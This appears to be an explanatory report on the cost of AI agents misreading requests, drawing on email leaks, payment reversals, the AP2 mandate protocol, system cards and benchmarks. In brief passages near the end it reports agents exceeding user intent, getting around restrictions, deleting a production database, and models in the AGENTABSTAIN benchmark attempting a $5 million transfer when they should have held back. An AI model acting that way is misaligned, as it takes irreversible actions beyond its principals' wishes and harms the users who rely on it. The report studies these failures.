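| Chris in the warehouse | 5% | $20 | $1 |
| Chris at a competitor | 0.2% | $30,000 | $60 |
| Right Chris, last year's file | 3% | $300 | $9 |

The competitor accounts for $60 of the $70 total. The agent can rule him out by checking that the address belongs to the manager's company, without asking her. That check would not prevent the other two mistakes, but they contribute only $10.

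The right file can also contain more than the manager realises. If the March workbook has a hidden sheet of salaries, sending it to the right Chris still discloses them.

### The Afghan data leak

In February 2022 an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet listing Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, many because their work for or with British forces put them at risk from the Taliban. Defence Secretary John Healey told Parliament in July 2025, in *Oral Statement on Afghan data breach*, that the official believed the file held 150 names. It held information on 18,714 applicants. This was a human error that did not involve AI.

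The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in *Explaining our approach to the MoD data breach* (2025) that the extra data was hidden and not evident to the sender. It accepted that the official had a legitimate reason to send the shorter list. The email went to the intended recipient, so checking the address would not have helped.

Written guidance did not prevent the leak either. BBC News' *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* reports that the ministry's rules already mentioned the need to remove hidden data. The House of Commons Defence Committee later concluded that the leak was "not simply an individual mistake" (quoted in Markson, 2026, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*). An agent may have an advantage here, because a program that reads a spreadsheet can usually read hidden rows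 and sheets as easily as visible ones. An agent that checks them could count the names and stop if it found thousands instead of 150.

#### Eighteen months unnoticed

The ministry discovered the leak on 14 August 2023, after someone posted details of ten people on Facebook, according to *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. (In his statement, Healey said nine.) The original recipient was a trusted contact, so a request to delete the file might have worked on the first day. After 18 months, the ministry could get Facebook to remove the posts but could not be sure who else had a copy of the file.

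Warning the people on the list risked spreading the information further. The ministry alerted some applicants in Pakistan within days but held back from contacting others for this reason. In September 2023 the High Court granted a super-injunction, an order that forbids reporting both a matter and the order itself. The court accepted that the Taliban would very likely obtain the data if the leak became widely known. The order lasted until July 2025. Correcting a disclosure can therefore expose the information to more people, which rarely happens when someone corrects a wrong date.

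#### What it cost

The government set up a secret resettlement scheme for people it judged to be at the highest risk from the leak who didn't qualify for its main scheme. In July 2025 the ministry estimated the cost at around £850 million for resettlement and at least £2.5 million for lawyers, plus an unknown amount for compensation claims. The National Audit Office did not have enough evidence to be confident in these estimates. The ministry had not recorded the scheme's spending separately and said this was because of the super-injunction.

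The £850 million estimate was based on resettling an expected 7,355 people. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) lowers that number to 4,926, mainly because the ministry has since found that many of the others qualify under the main scheme. The government still pays to resettle them, but that money is not part of the cost of the error because they would have been entitled to a place without the leak.

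At the ministry's estimate of £128,000 a person, 4,926 people would cost about £630 million. This is a rough figure because the £128,000 includes spending from 2023 onwards but counts only people due to arrive from April 2025. Dividing the expected cost of all the Afghan schemes since 2021 by everyone they may resettle gives about £120,000 each, or about £590 million for the 4,926 people.

Nearly all of this money was spent on preventing harm, and it may have provided less protection than ministers hoped. Paul Rimmer, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the policy in 2025, concluded that being on the spreadsheet was "highly unlikely" to be what prompted the Taliban to act against someone, though he stressed that any such judgement was uncertain. Ministers had approved the scheme in 2023, before his review and without knowing how far the file had spread. The totals exclude what the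 Afghans suffered, including the fear of being found.

#### An earlier email

In September 2021 the same relocation programme had sent emails that revealed Afghan applicants' email addresses to one another. The ICO (2023) found that two recipients had replied to everyone on one list, and one of them had given their location.

The ministry asked the recipients to delete the email, change their email addresses and submit the new ones through a secure form. A new address makes the old one less useful to anyone looking for its owner, but it doesn't hide a location that everyone on the list has seen. The ministry later agreed to pay up to £4,000 to each of 277 people, a total of about £1.1 million at most.

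### How often email goes to the wrong person

Misdirected email is the most common incident that organisations report to the ICO. The regulator received 1,744 such reports in 2023, or 16% of the total, according to Beyond Encryption, which sells email security. Egress, which sells similar products, puts the share at 18% over three years. Both companies benefit if the problem looks serious, though both cite the regulator as their source. The law firm Pinsent Masons attributes 10% of the cyber incidents it handled in 2024 to misdirected communications.

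These figures don't give the chance that any one email is misdirected, because nobody has compared them with the number of emails that reached the right recipient. They also omit mistakes that organisations don't have to report. The Ministry of Defence counted 49 data breaches between 2021 and 2025 in the unit that handled Afghan applications, and judged only seven serious enough to report to the ICO. If other organisations are similar, the official count covers a small and unusually harmful share of the mistakes. The published categories also don't separate errors by AI agents from errors by people.

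### A mistaken meeting reminder

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an email to an outsider is in R4, the irreversible class, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Some irreversible messages, such as a mistaken reminder, still aren't costly.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "remind everyone about Thursday's review". She means the design review with her own team, but the agent emails eight clients about a budget review that isn't until next month. She notices within the hour and sends a correction. If each client spends 30 seconds on each email, they lose eight minutes in total. If she doesn't notice until Friday, after three clients have each wasted 40 minutes on a call that nobody else joined, they lose two hours. The clients remember the reminder in both cases, but a correction that arrives before Thursday makes it harmless.

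If the chance of this misreading is 2% and the mistake is corrected quickly, the expected loss to the clients is about 10 seconds. A question that takes the user 20 seconds to answer would take more time than it saves.

The class can depend on how the agent sends the reminder. When a change sends notifications as a side effect, Waghmare and Sufi rate it by whether someone can reverse the change itself. If the agent moves a calendar event and the calendar program notifies the eight clients, the action is rated as a calendar change. If the agent emails the clients the new time directly, the action is rated R4, although they receive the same information.

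An agent can't treat all reminders as harmless. "Reminder: Thursday's meeting about closing the Leeds office" is routine for the managers planning the closure. But if the agent is asked to remind "everyone" and takes that to mean everyone in the Leeds office, the staff learn that they may lose their jobs, and a correction sent a minute later would only confirm that the managers had meant to keep it from them.

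## Payments: when money can be recovered

Money paid by mistake can be returned, unlike a leaked secret. If an agent misreads "give Sarah a bonus" and pays the wrong Sarah $500, she can send all of it back. If she doesn't want to, whether the user can recover the money without her agreement depends on how the agent paid and how long ago.

### Authorisation, clearing and settlement

Suppose an agent buys a pair of shoes for $120 with the user's card. The payment goes through three stages:

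1. Authorisation: the bank that issued the card checks that the card is valid and has enough credit, and reserves $120.
2. Clearing: the shop's bank and the card issuer exchange the details of what one owes the other.
3. Settlement: the money moves between the banks.

Authorisation takes seconds, but settlement usually takes a day or more. Until the shop submits the payment for clearing, it can cancel the order and release the reserved $120. After that it has to send a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction and may take several days to arrive. A user who spots the wrong shoes the same evening should therefore ask the shop to cancel right away.

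### Four ways to pay

The table compares who can reverse a payment after the payer has approved it. Details differ between countries and providers.

| Route | Who can reverse it | Until when | Must the recipient agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The shop, by cancelling or refunding; the card issuer, by a chargeback | Cancelling: until clearing. Chargeback: often about 120 days | To a refund, yes. To a chargeback, no, but the shop can contest it |
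| Ordinary bank transfer (US) | The sender, through its bank, for certain errors | Five banking days after settlement | No, but the reversal fails if the account is empty |
| Instant transfer | The recipient, by sending the money back | Final within seconds | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency (Bitcoin) | The recipient, by sending it back | Practically final after about an hour | Yes |

In a chargeback, the card issuer takes the money back from the shop's bank on the cardholder's behalf. This is the strongest protection in the table, but it mainly covers fraud, goods that never arrive and goods that don't match their description. If the agent orders a red jacket for a user who wanted a blue one, and the shop delivers the red one, the user generally has no grounds for a chargeback because the shop delivered what was ordered.

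The row for ordinary transfers describes the Automated Clearing House, the network behind most American payrolls. Nacha, the organisation that writes its rules, allows reversals for errors such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient, but not because the payer regrets a purchase. Payers in the European Union are less able to reverse a transfer, because their bank can ask for the money back but usually needs the recipient's consent. If the payer supplied the wrong account number, the bank has to make a reasonable effort to recover the money but doesn't have to replace it.

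Instant transfers complete all three stages within seconds. Payments on the US services FedNow and RTP are final once completed, so the sender's bank can only request a return. A wire transfer, which American companies use for large sums, is also normally final once the recipient's bank has accepted it.

Because instant transfers are hard to reverse, checks before payment matter more. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before sending a transfer. This catches a mistyped number, but not an agent that picked the wrong Sarah, because her name matches her account number.

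A Bitcoin payer can sometimes replace a payment before the network records it in a block, which takes about ten minutes on average. Each further block makes the payment harder to undo, and many recipients treat it as final after six blocks. No bank or operator can then reverse it. But an exchange that holds its customers' coins can correct its own records, which made a great difference in the Bithumb case.

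The earlier numerical comparison used a 50% chance of undoing a payment. That figure could therefore be much too low for a card order that the shop hasn't shipped, and much too high for bitcoin sent to a stranger.

### Wrong item, wrong amount, wrong payee

An agent can misread a payment request in three main ways, and the recipient has a different reason to cooperate in each:

- Wrong item. The agent buys office chairs when the user wanted garden chairs. The seller did nothing wrong, so the user relies on its returns policy or on a legal right to cancel. Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, but not tickets for a concert on a fixed date. US federal law has no general right of this kind for online purchases.
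- Wrong amount. The agent pays a builder the full $6,000 when the user meant the $600 deposit. A builder who wants to keep the customer will probably return the difference or count it towards the final bill. One who is worried about getting paid may hold on to it. If the agent pays too little instead, the user can send the rest, perhaps with a late fee.
- Wrong payee. The agent pays a stranger, who has no business relationship to protect. The right payee is also still waiting, so the user may have to find the same sum twice while trying to recover the first payment.

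A full refund may not cover everything the user loses. Suppose a user asks for "the standing desk we looked at", meaning one on sale for $400, and the agent buys a similar desk for $450. The shop refunds all $450, but the user pays $45 to ship the desk back, and by then the sale has ended and the right desk costs $500. The user ends up spending $545 instead of $400, so the error costs $145. The user also spends time on the return and waits longer for a desk.

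If the right desk has sold out, the user also loses the chance to buy it. Smaller losses can remain even after a refund. A card issuer may convert a foreign refund at a worse exchange rate than the original payment, and a ticket seller may keep its booking fee.

### The Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent $894 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. The fullest account is *In re* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's opinion on the lawsuits that followed.

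Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August it was supposed to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the whole loan as repaid and direct the $894 million of principal still owing to an internal account. The software sent payments out of the bank unless staff overrode this in three separate fields, and they filled in only one.

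Three people had to approve the transaction, and all three believed that one field was enough. The software then displayed a warning: "Funds will be sent out of the bank. Do you want to continue?" It didn't give the amount. The employee who saw it expected $7.8 million in interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "Yes".

The staff understood their instructions but were wrong about the software, so this was not a misreading. The case still shows what can happen when recipients want to keep the money. Citibank found the discrepancy the next morning, about 15 hours after the transfers, and began requesting repayment that afternoon. Managers for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused.

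The lenders had a strong financial reason to keep the money. Revlon was in deep trouble, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Returning the $500 million would have meant exchanging cash for debt that investors valued at perhaps $100 million to $150 million.

They also argued that the law let them keep the money. *In re* (Park, 2022), a separate opinion by one of the appeal judges, explains that people who receive money by mistake usually have to return it, but that an exception can protect a creditor who was owed the money. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it. The trial court accepted this argument in 2021 and let the lenders keep the money. In September 2022 the appeals court overturned that decision, because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't due for another three years.

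Insurance Journal (2022) reported in December 2022 that all ten managers had reached an agreement with Citibank, and BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that they agreed to return the money. By then, Citibank had been without it for 28 months. At an assumed interest rate of 2% a year, losing the use of $500 million for that long costs about $23 million, before legal fees. A court order had at least stopped the managers from moving the money in the meantime.

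The bank recognised its mistake within a day, but that alone was not enough to recover the money. An estimate for a payment like this also needs to include the chance that the recipient will cooperate, which is lower if they believe the payer owes them money.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, based on a Financial Times report, says that two employees missed the error before the bank processed it. A third noticed it 90 minutes later, and the bank reversed the entry several hours after that, with no money having left the bank.

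The $81 trillion was about 90,000 times the Revlon principal, but Citigroup says the error affected neither the bank nor the customer. The entry was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, so the bank could correct it without asking anyone. Citigroup also says its controls would have stopped the money from leaving. It has an interest in saying so, although no bank could have paid out that much anyway.

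Two cases are too few to show how closely losses follow nominal sums in general, but they suggest a way to estimate the stakes of a payment. An agent should start with the most money that could leave the account, which may be far less than the amount in the instruction. For example, someone with $3,000 in the bank and no overdraft can't lose $30,000 to an extra zero. The agent should then consider who would receive the money and whether they would send it back.

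### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoins

On 6 February 2026 the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb credited customers with bitcoin when it meant to give them won, the national currency. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026), 249 winners of a promotion should have shared 620,000 won, about $420. They received 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $41 billion. (Some reports, such as Crypto Valley Journal's *Bithumb accidentally distributes USD 44 billion worth of Bitcoin to users*, give 695 recipients, but Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, also gives 249, based on data submitted to a member of parliament.)

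It is well established that an employee confused the units while entering the prizes, but nothing in the reports suggests that the employee misunderstood the instruction. An agent could produce the same result by misreading the instruction. If someone tells it to "credit each winner with 2,000", and the last promotion paid out in a cryptocurrency, either unit is a plausible reading.

The credits existed only in Bithumb's internal records. Crypto Valley Journal reports that none reached the Bitcoin network and that no user withdrew any. Bithumb stopped trading and withdrawals about 40 minutes after the payout. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb recovers most of 620,000 Bitcoins erroneously sent in promotion* (2026) reports that the exchange took back 618,212 bitcoins immediately. Users had already sold the other 1,788, and Bithumb soon recovered 93% of those, which left it 125 short.

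Correcting the records didn't undo the trading. The sales briefly pushed the price on Bithumb down about 17%, and other customers panicked and sold at the low price. Bithumb paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to Lee. The 125 missing bitcoins were worth about 12 billion won at the price before the fall. Even if Bithumb had recovered none of them, the compensation and the missing bitcoins together would have been about 0.02% of the nominal sum.

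The final shortfall is probably much smaller, because only four users refused to repay. Bithumb sued them and had won three of the cases by November, according to *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* (홍, 2026), a Korean-language news story. The fourth and largest case, for about 500 million won, was still pending. Korean law requires people to return gains they have no legal reason to keep, and a lawyer quoted in the story thought the users must have realised they had received far more than the promotion promised.

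Recipients of a mistaken payment can also lose money by repaying it. The head of South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service said that users should in principle return the bitcoins themselves. Someone who sold a bitcoin for 81 million won while the price was down and had to buy one back at 98 million would lose 17 million won.

After the error, Bithumb promised to require at least two people to approve such payouts. Three people approved the Revlon payment, and all shared the same false belief, so an extra approver may add little. Checking the payout against an independent fact would have worked better. Bithumb held about 46,000 bitcoins, so a program could have rejected a payout of 620,000 without any information about the promotion. In April, the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) set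 out plans for exchanges to compare their records with their actual holdings in real time.

A similar check can protect an agent's user. If the user's supplier invoices are usually between $200 and $900, a program can hold a payment of $9,000 until the user confirms it. The check doesn't catch mistakes that look ordinary, such as paying the wrong $400 invoice.

### What a signed mandate records

When a person pays by card on a shop's website, the shop can reasonably assume they chose what is in the basket. When an agent pays, neither the shop nor the bank knows what the user told the agent to do. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025, gives them evidence in the form of mandates, which are digital records of what the user authorised. Each mandate has a cryptographic signature that makes later changes detectable.

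AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a later version, uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. It describes two ways of working:

- If the user is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the order. The user then sees the order on a screen that no language model controls, and signs it.
- If the user is absent, they sign a set of constraints in advance. The agent later signs a specific order, and the shop and the payment provider check that it satisfies the constraints. Ordinary program code has to do this checking, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

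A maximum price limits the loss from each order, but it limits the total loss only if the agent can't use it repeatedly. Ten wrong orders of $90 cost more than one of $500. Version 0.2 therefore lets an agent reuse the same constraints only if the first order was rejected, and it recommends that the constraints expire as soon as the task allows.

None of these checks can verify that the constraints match what the user meant. In version 0.2, the agent writes the mandates after working out the user's task, and the specification doesn't cover how it does so. Suppose a user asks for "two concert tickets, up to $1,000", meaning $1,000 for both, and the agent writes a constraint of $1,000 per ticket. An order for $1,800 would then pass every check.

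The best chance to catch a misreading is before the user signs. In the first version of AP2, a mandate for an absent user can include a "prompt playback", the agent's description of how it interpreted the request. A playback of "two tickets at up to $1,000 each" makes the misreading visible, but one that repeats "two concert tickets, up to $1,000" is as ambiguous as the request. People also miss errors in front of them, as the studies of planted defects found, so a signature shows that the user approved the text but not that they noticed any error in it.

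The shop can also catch some misreadings. In AP2's example, a user wants two tickets as close to the stage as possible for at most $1,000, and three kinds of seat would fit. The shop may ask the user to choose, or it may sell the cheapest seats that meet the conditions. It could lose the sale if it asks or face a return if it guesses, so it decides based on its own costs, which can differ from the user's.

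### Who bears the loss

The first version of AP2 includes a guide to disputes, which it describes as non-binding because each payment network sets its own liability rules. Two of its scenarios concern an agent that picks the wrong item. If the user signed the final order, the signature is evidence that they approved the item. If the agent broke the user's constraints, for example by exceeding the budget, comparing the order with those constraints shows the violation.

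The guide has no scenario for an order that satisfies the constraints but isn't what the user meant. Suppose the user wants shoes for trail running but asks for "running shoes under $100" and signs a mandate in those words. The agent buys road shoes for $90. The shop has a valid mandate and delivered what the agent ordered, so the evidence favours the shop. Any evidence of a misreading, such as an earlier remark about muddy hills, would be in the user's conversation with the agent. AP2 is meant to keep such conversations private, so the shop and the bank would not normally see it.

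AP2's principles place responsibility on a user, a merchant or a card issuer in most cases, and on the agent only when one of its crucial decisions was wrong. Misreading a request arguably counts as such a decision, though their example is an agent taken over by a fraudster. Even if it does, software can't pay damages, so someone would still have to decide whether the agent's developer should.

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The user therefore usually can't get out of a purchase just because an agent made it. The outcome may be different if the seller made an error or knew that the order was a mistake.

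The user's bank is unlikely to cover the loss either. Regulation E, the US rules for electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits consumers' liability for unauthorised transfers. But the official commentary says that a consumer who gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Whether the same reasoning applies to an AI agent is unsettled, but a user whose agent stayed within its authority has an even weaker case than one whose agent exceeded it.

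A claim against the agent's developer is the least certain way to recover money. It would depend on the contract, which often limits the developer's liability, and on whether the developer's carelessness caused the misreading. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they deal with injury, damaged property and lost data, so a user who has only lost money on the wrong shoes can't rely on them.

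There are reasonable arguments for having either the user or the developer bear the loss. The user knows what they meant and can word the request more carefully. The developer can reduce misreadings for every user and can spread the cost among them. If one purchase in a thousand goes wrong and the average loss is $100, a developer could reimburse every victim for about 10 cents a purchase. Some users would then check their orders less carefully, and others might claim a misreading when they had merely changed their minds. A signed mandate would help settle such claims only if it recorded the user's words as well as the agent's version of them.

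## How well the cost can be judged in advance

Before an agent pays an invoice, it can look up the amount, the payee and the account balance, and often how long the payment will stay reversible. But it can't look up the chance that it has misread the request, or how soon the user will spot a mistake. To estimate those, it needs evidence from other cases, such as trials that count mistakes, labels that people have given to tools, and reports of past accidents, or else it has to rely on its own judgement.

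### Counting an agent's mistakes

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking. OpenAI's safety report, the *Operator System Card* (2025), describes a trial in which the agent received 100 requests of the kind OpenAI expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The trial version had none of the safeguards that OpenAI added before release.

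Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other five to be irreversible to some degree, or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
- email labels wrongly removed in bulk
- a second case of labels wrongly removed in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

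The losses from these five mistakes differ widely. Nobody can send back a cooked meal, but the loss is small. The reminder takes seconds to correct, but a missed dose could be serious. OpenAI didn't estimate the money or time lost to any of the mistakes, so the trial is much more useful for judging how often an agent goes wrong than how much is lost when it does.

Even the frequency of mistakes is uncertain, because 100 requests is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 21% for the overall error rate and about 2% to 11% for the more serious mistakes. Five of the 13 mistakes, or 38%, were serious, but the interval for that share is 18% to 64%.

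The trial provides almost no evidence about rare mistakes. OpenAI gives a large transfer to the wrong party as an example of a severe mistake. None occurred in the trial, but a mistake that happens in one request out of 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing in a trial of 100 requests. All these figures also assume that the requests were a random sample of what people ask for, but OpenAI had to guess what people would ask for before the launch.

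The mistakes may not all have been misreadings. OpenAI doesn't give the causes, and an email can go to the wrong person because the agent misunderstood who the user meant or because it clicked the wrong name. In other tests, Operator copied Bitcoin wallet addresses incorrectly because it read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates these influences more carefully, studying randomness, ambiguous instructions and variation in how an agent plans the same task. Only the ambiguous instructions correspond to misreadings. The 13 mistakes are therefore best treated as an upper limit on the number of misreadings that caused a visible nuisance in the trial.

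OpenAI then had Operator ask for confirmation before it finished a purchase or sent an email, and reports that this reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which seems optimistic. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, so for a 90% reduction, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were shown. If they caught only 39%, as participants did in the study of planted coding defects, confirmations would stop about 36% of the mistakes. A wrong name on an email is easier to spot than a subtle bug, so the true figure may be between 36% and 90%. The 90% could also be correct if it gives more weight to severe mistakes, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured risk.

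### Later system cards

Operator's original model is long out of date, and current agents may well make fewer of these mistakes, but how many fewer is hard to tell. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025, it repeated the confirmation test. The confirmation rate rose from 92% to 94%, and reached 100% for financial transactions (OpenAI, 2025). For mistakes, OpenAI referred back to the earlier card and gave no new count.

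OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in coding tasks, although the absolute rates were low. In a test of whether models can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites but equally good at finishing tasks without overwriting anything. OpenAI planted the conflicting changes, so the test shows how the models handle such conflicts but not how often users run into them.

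OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a much larger sample. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. Estimating expected error cost requires an absolute rate, and this ratio would be the same whether the rates were 2% for Sol and 1% for Astra or 0.02% and 0.01%. Misaligned behaviour is also a different category from misreading, since an agent can understand a request and still get around a restriction to fulfil it.

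Operator's figure of 13 in 100 is in some ways still more useful than the newer figures for judging the chance that an agent will misread an ordinary request, because it has a numerator, a denominator and a description of what went wrong.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents through its public API, which other companies use to access its models. In February 2026, it reported that only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

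With almost a million calls, sampling error is negligible, and the 95% interval is about 0.02 percentage points either side of the estimate. The estimate's accuracy depends mainly on whether Claude's labels are right, and a larger sample wouldn't help with that. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, although they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. They also couldn't separate real actions from simulated ones, so some of the financial trades, for example, may never have taken place.

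Claude also rated the risk of each call on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong and 10 meant possible substantial harm. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and trading cryptocurrency autonomously for profit averaged 2.2. Anthropic advises using these scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements. The scores can't be converted into dollars, and there is no evidence that a 4.4 is twice as bad as a 2.2.

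#### Calls and tasks

Rating calls one at a time is a poor way to judge whole tasks. Suppose one agent makes 99 reversible edits to a program and another sends one email. Only 1% of the calls are irreversible, but half of the tasks have an irreversible outcome. Anthropic acknowledges that long tasks contribute more calls to its sample than short ones. Software engineering, where agents make many small edits, accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample.

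The longer a task is, the more likely it is to include an irreversible step. If each step had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 33% of 50-step tasks would include at least one. Real steps aren't independent, because a customer service agent sends many emails and a coding agent may send none, so the true share could be much lower. Anthropic can't calculate that share because it can't reliably link separate API requests into one session.

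Ratings of single calls also miss combined harm, as when an agent deletes a backup and then the database.

#### A small share and a large cost

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which eight are irreversible, and each call has a 2% chance of being based on a misreading. A reversible mistake costs $1 on average and an irreversible one costs $500. The expected cost is then about $100, of which $20 comes from the 992 reversible calls and $80 from the eight irreversible ones.

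If reversible and irreversible calls are equally likely to follow from a misreading, the irreversible ones account for most of the cost when an irreversible mistake costs on average more than 124 times as much as a reversible one. A mistaken payment or a leaked file could easily cost that much more, but a typo in a customer email probably wouldn't. Reversible actions could also account for most of the cost, because some, such as taking an online shop offline, are expensive until they are undone. The 0.8% figure is a share of actions rather than losses, so it can't show which kind of mistake costs more in total.

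### Whether labels agree

An agent could look up a reversibility label for each tool instead of judging reversibility itself. Two comparisons by Waghmare and Sufi, both using their registry of draft labels, show how far such labels can diverge. The registry's labels run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible).

The first comparison used the hints that developers attach to tools under the Model Context Protocol. Waghmare and Sufi converted each set of hints into one of their classes. For example, a tool marked as read-only became R0, and one that changes something and deals with outside systems became R4. Of the 481 tools they could classify this way, 363 matched their registry label and 118 (25%) did not.

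Agreement was much better for the easy cases. The table is recalculated from their published counts.

| Registry label | Tools compared | Hints gave the same class |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 303 | 280 (92%) |
| Some effect (R1 to R4) | 178 | 83 (47%) |

For tools that can do damage, the hints and the registry agreed less than half the time. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the hints have no category for compensable actions, so all 13 compensable tools were put in another class. In 85 of the 118 differences, the hints gave the more cautious class. But ten tools that had no effect according to their hints were irreversible according to the registry, and an agent that trusted the hints would have used them freely.

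For the other comparison, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 of those, or 51%. An AI system proposed the ratings for 139 of the tools, and he approved them in batches.

The figures of 75% for the hints and 51% for the registry don't measure accuracy, because neither comparison established what the tools do. Waghmare and Sufi also drafted the registry's labels with AI assistance, so the registry and the reviewer could agree because they share a mistake. When they disagree, either could be right. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong because it didn't account for an option that lets a search tool write to a file.

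The 51% doesn't apply to the whole registry either. Waghmare and Sufi chose similar numbers of tools from most classes, so tools with no effect, which are probably the easiest to label, made up only 23% of the sample, compared with 62% of the registry.

Of the 73 ratings that differed from the registry, 67 were higher. Random errors would be more evenly split, so the reviewer was probably applying a stricter rule, for instance by counting the possibility that an outsider sees a change. Waghmare and Sufi mention this as one source of differences. Adding reviewers would not resolve the disagreement unless they first agreed on which effects count.

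To check whether a label is accurate, someone has to run the tool, try to undo its effect and compare the result with the label. The paper's experiments covered a handful of tools this way, and a Git commit labelled as restorable was not fully restorable during a merge. Testing hundreds of tools would take far longer than rating them, but each test would have a right answer.

### Whether agents stop when they should

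An agent that judged costs well would presumably stop more often when the cost of a mistake was high. *AGENTABSTAIN* tests something close to this. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one version is safe to carry out, and the other has a single change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question, such as a missing detail or much more serious consequences.

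An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first version and holds back in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. To decide whether an agent held back, the researchers checked its tool calls for the critical action and had a language model judge its final reply.

The table gives results for 17 models on the two kinds of task most relevant to misreadings, and the average over all eight kinds in the benchmark.

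| Reason to hold back | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous action | 38.9% | 19.2% (GPT-4o) | 53.3% (GLM-5) |
| High stakes | 36.4% | 6.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 53.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| All eight kinds | 45.7% | 33.0% (GPT-4o) | 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Each kind has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted them once. With 30 pairs, a score of 53% has a 95% interval from about 36% to 70%, so the ranking of individual models within a row is unreliable. The low averages are more reliable because they combine results from 17 models. Newer models have since come out.

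Most failures came from acting too readily. The models acted correctly in 81% of the benchmark tasks where they should act and held back correctly in 59% of those where they should not. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bias in agents that operate a computer, which tend to pursue a goal even when it is infeasible or unsafe. In the most extreme case that Liu and colleagues report, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

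The models also held back correctly at similar rates in tasks that involved changing the environment (58.5%) and tasks that only asked for information (61.8%). An agent that weighed the consequences of mistakes should usually be more careful with tasks that change the environment, although wrong information can also do harm.

Still, the benchmark tests whether an agent decides to stop, without having it estimate what a mistake would cost. A failure therefore doesn't show whether the agent's estimate was wrong or the agent ignored a good one. An agent could recognise that a $5 million transfer is dangerous and make it anyway because it was sure of the user's intention. Another could pass by following a rule to ask before every large payment, without estimating anything. The scoring also gives every failure the same weight, so the transfer counts no more than a badly sourced briefing.

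Data from real use have the same gap. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent can recognize some of its own uncertainty, but notes that it may be asking at the wrong moments. A task's complexity also doesn't measure how much harm a misreading could do, since a single line of code can delete a database.

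### Which accidents get reported

Reported accidents involve real losses, but they are a biased guide to how much damage a mistake usually does, because people are more likely to report the serious ones. Reporters around the world covered an agent's deletion of the production database at PocketOS, but nobody writes an article when an agent archives the wrong folder and the user spends ten minutes moving it back.

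This effect can be strong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents make 10,000 misreadings that cost $10 each and ten that cost $50,000 each, for an average of about $60. If the press covers one of the small misreadings and five of the large ones, the average cost of the reported misreadings is about $41,700, nearly 700 times the true average.

Public registers of incidents that rely on the news are biased toward what journalists cover. The OECD's register, for example, includes *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) because journalists covered the launch of a model. A search of the register would therefore return widely discussed risks alongside actual losses, but few of the small mistakes that make up most of an agent's errors.

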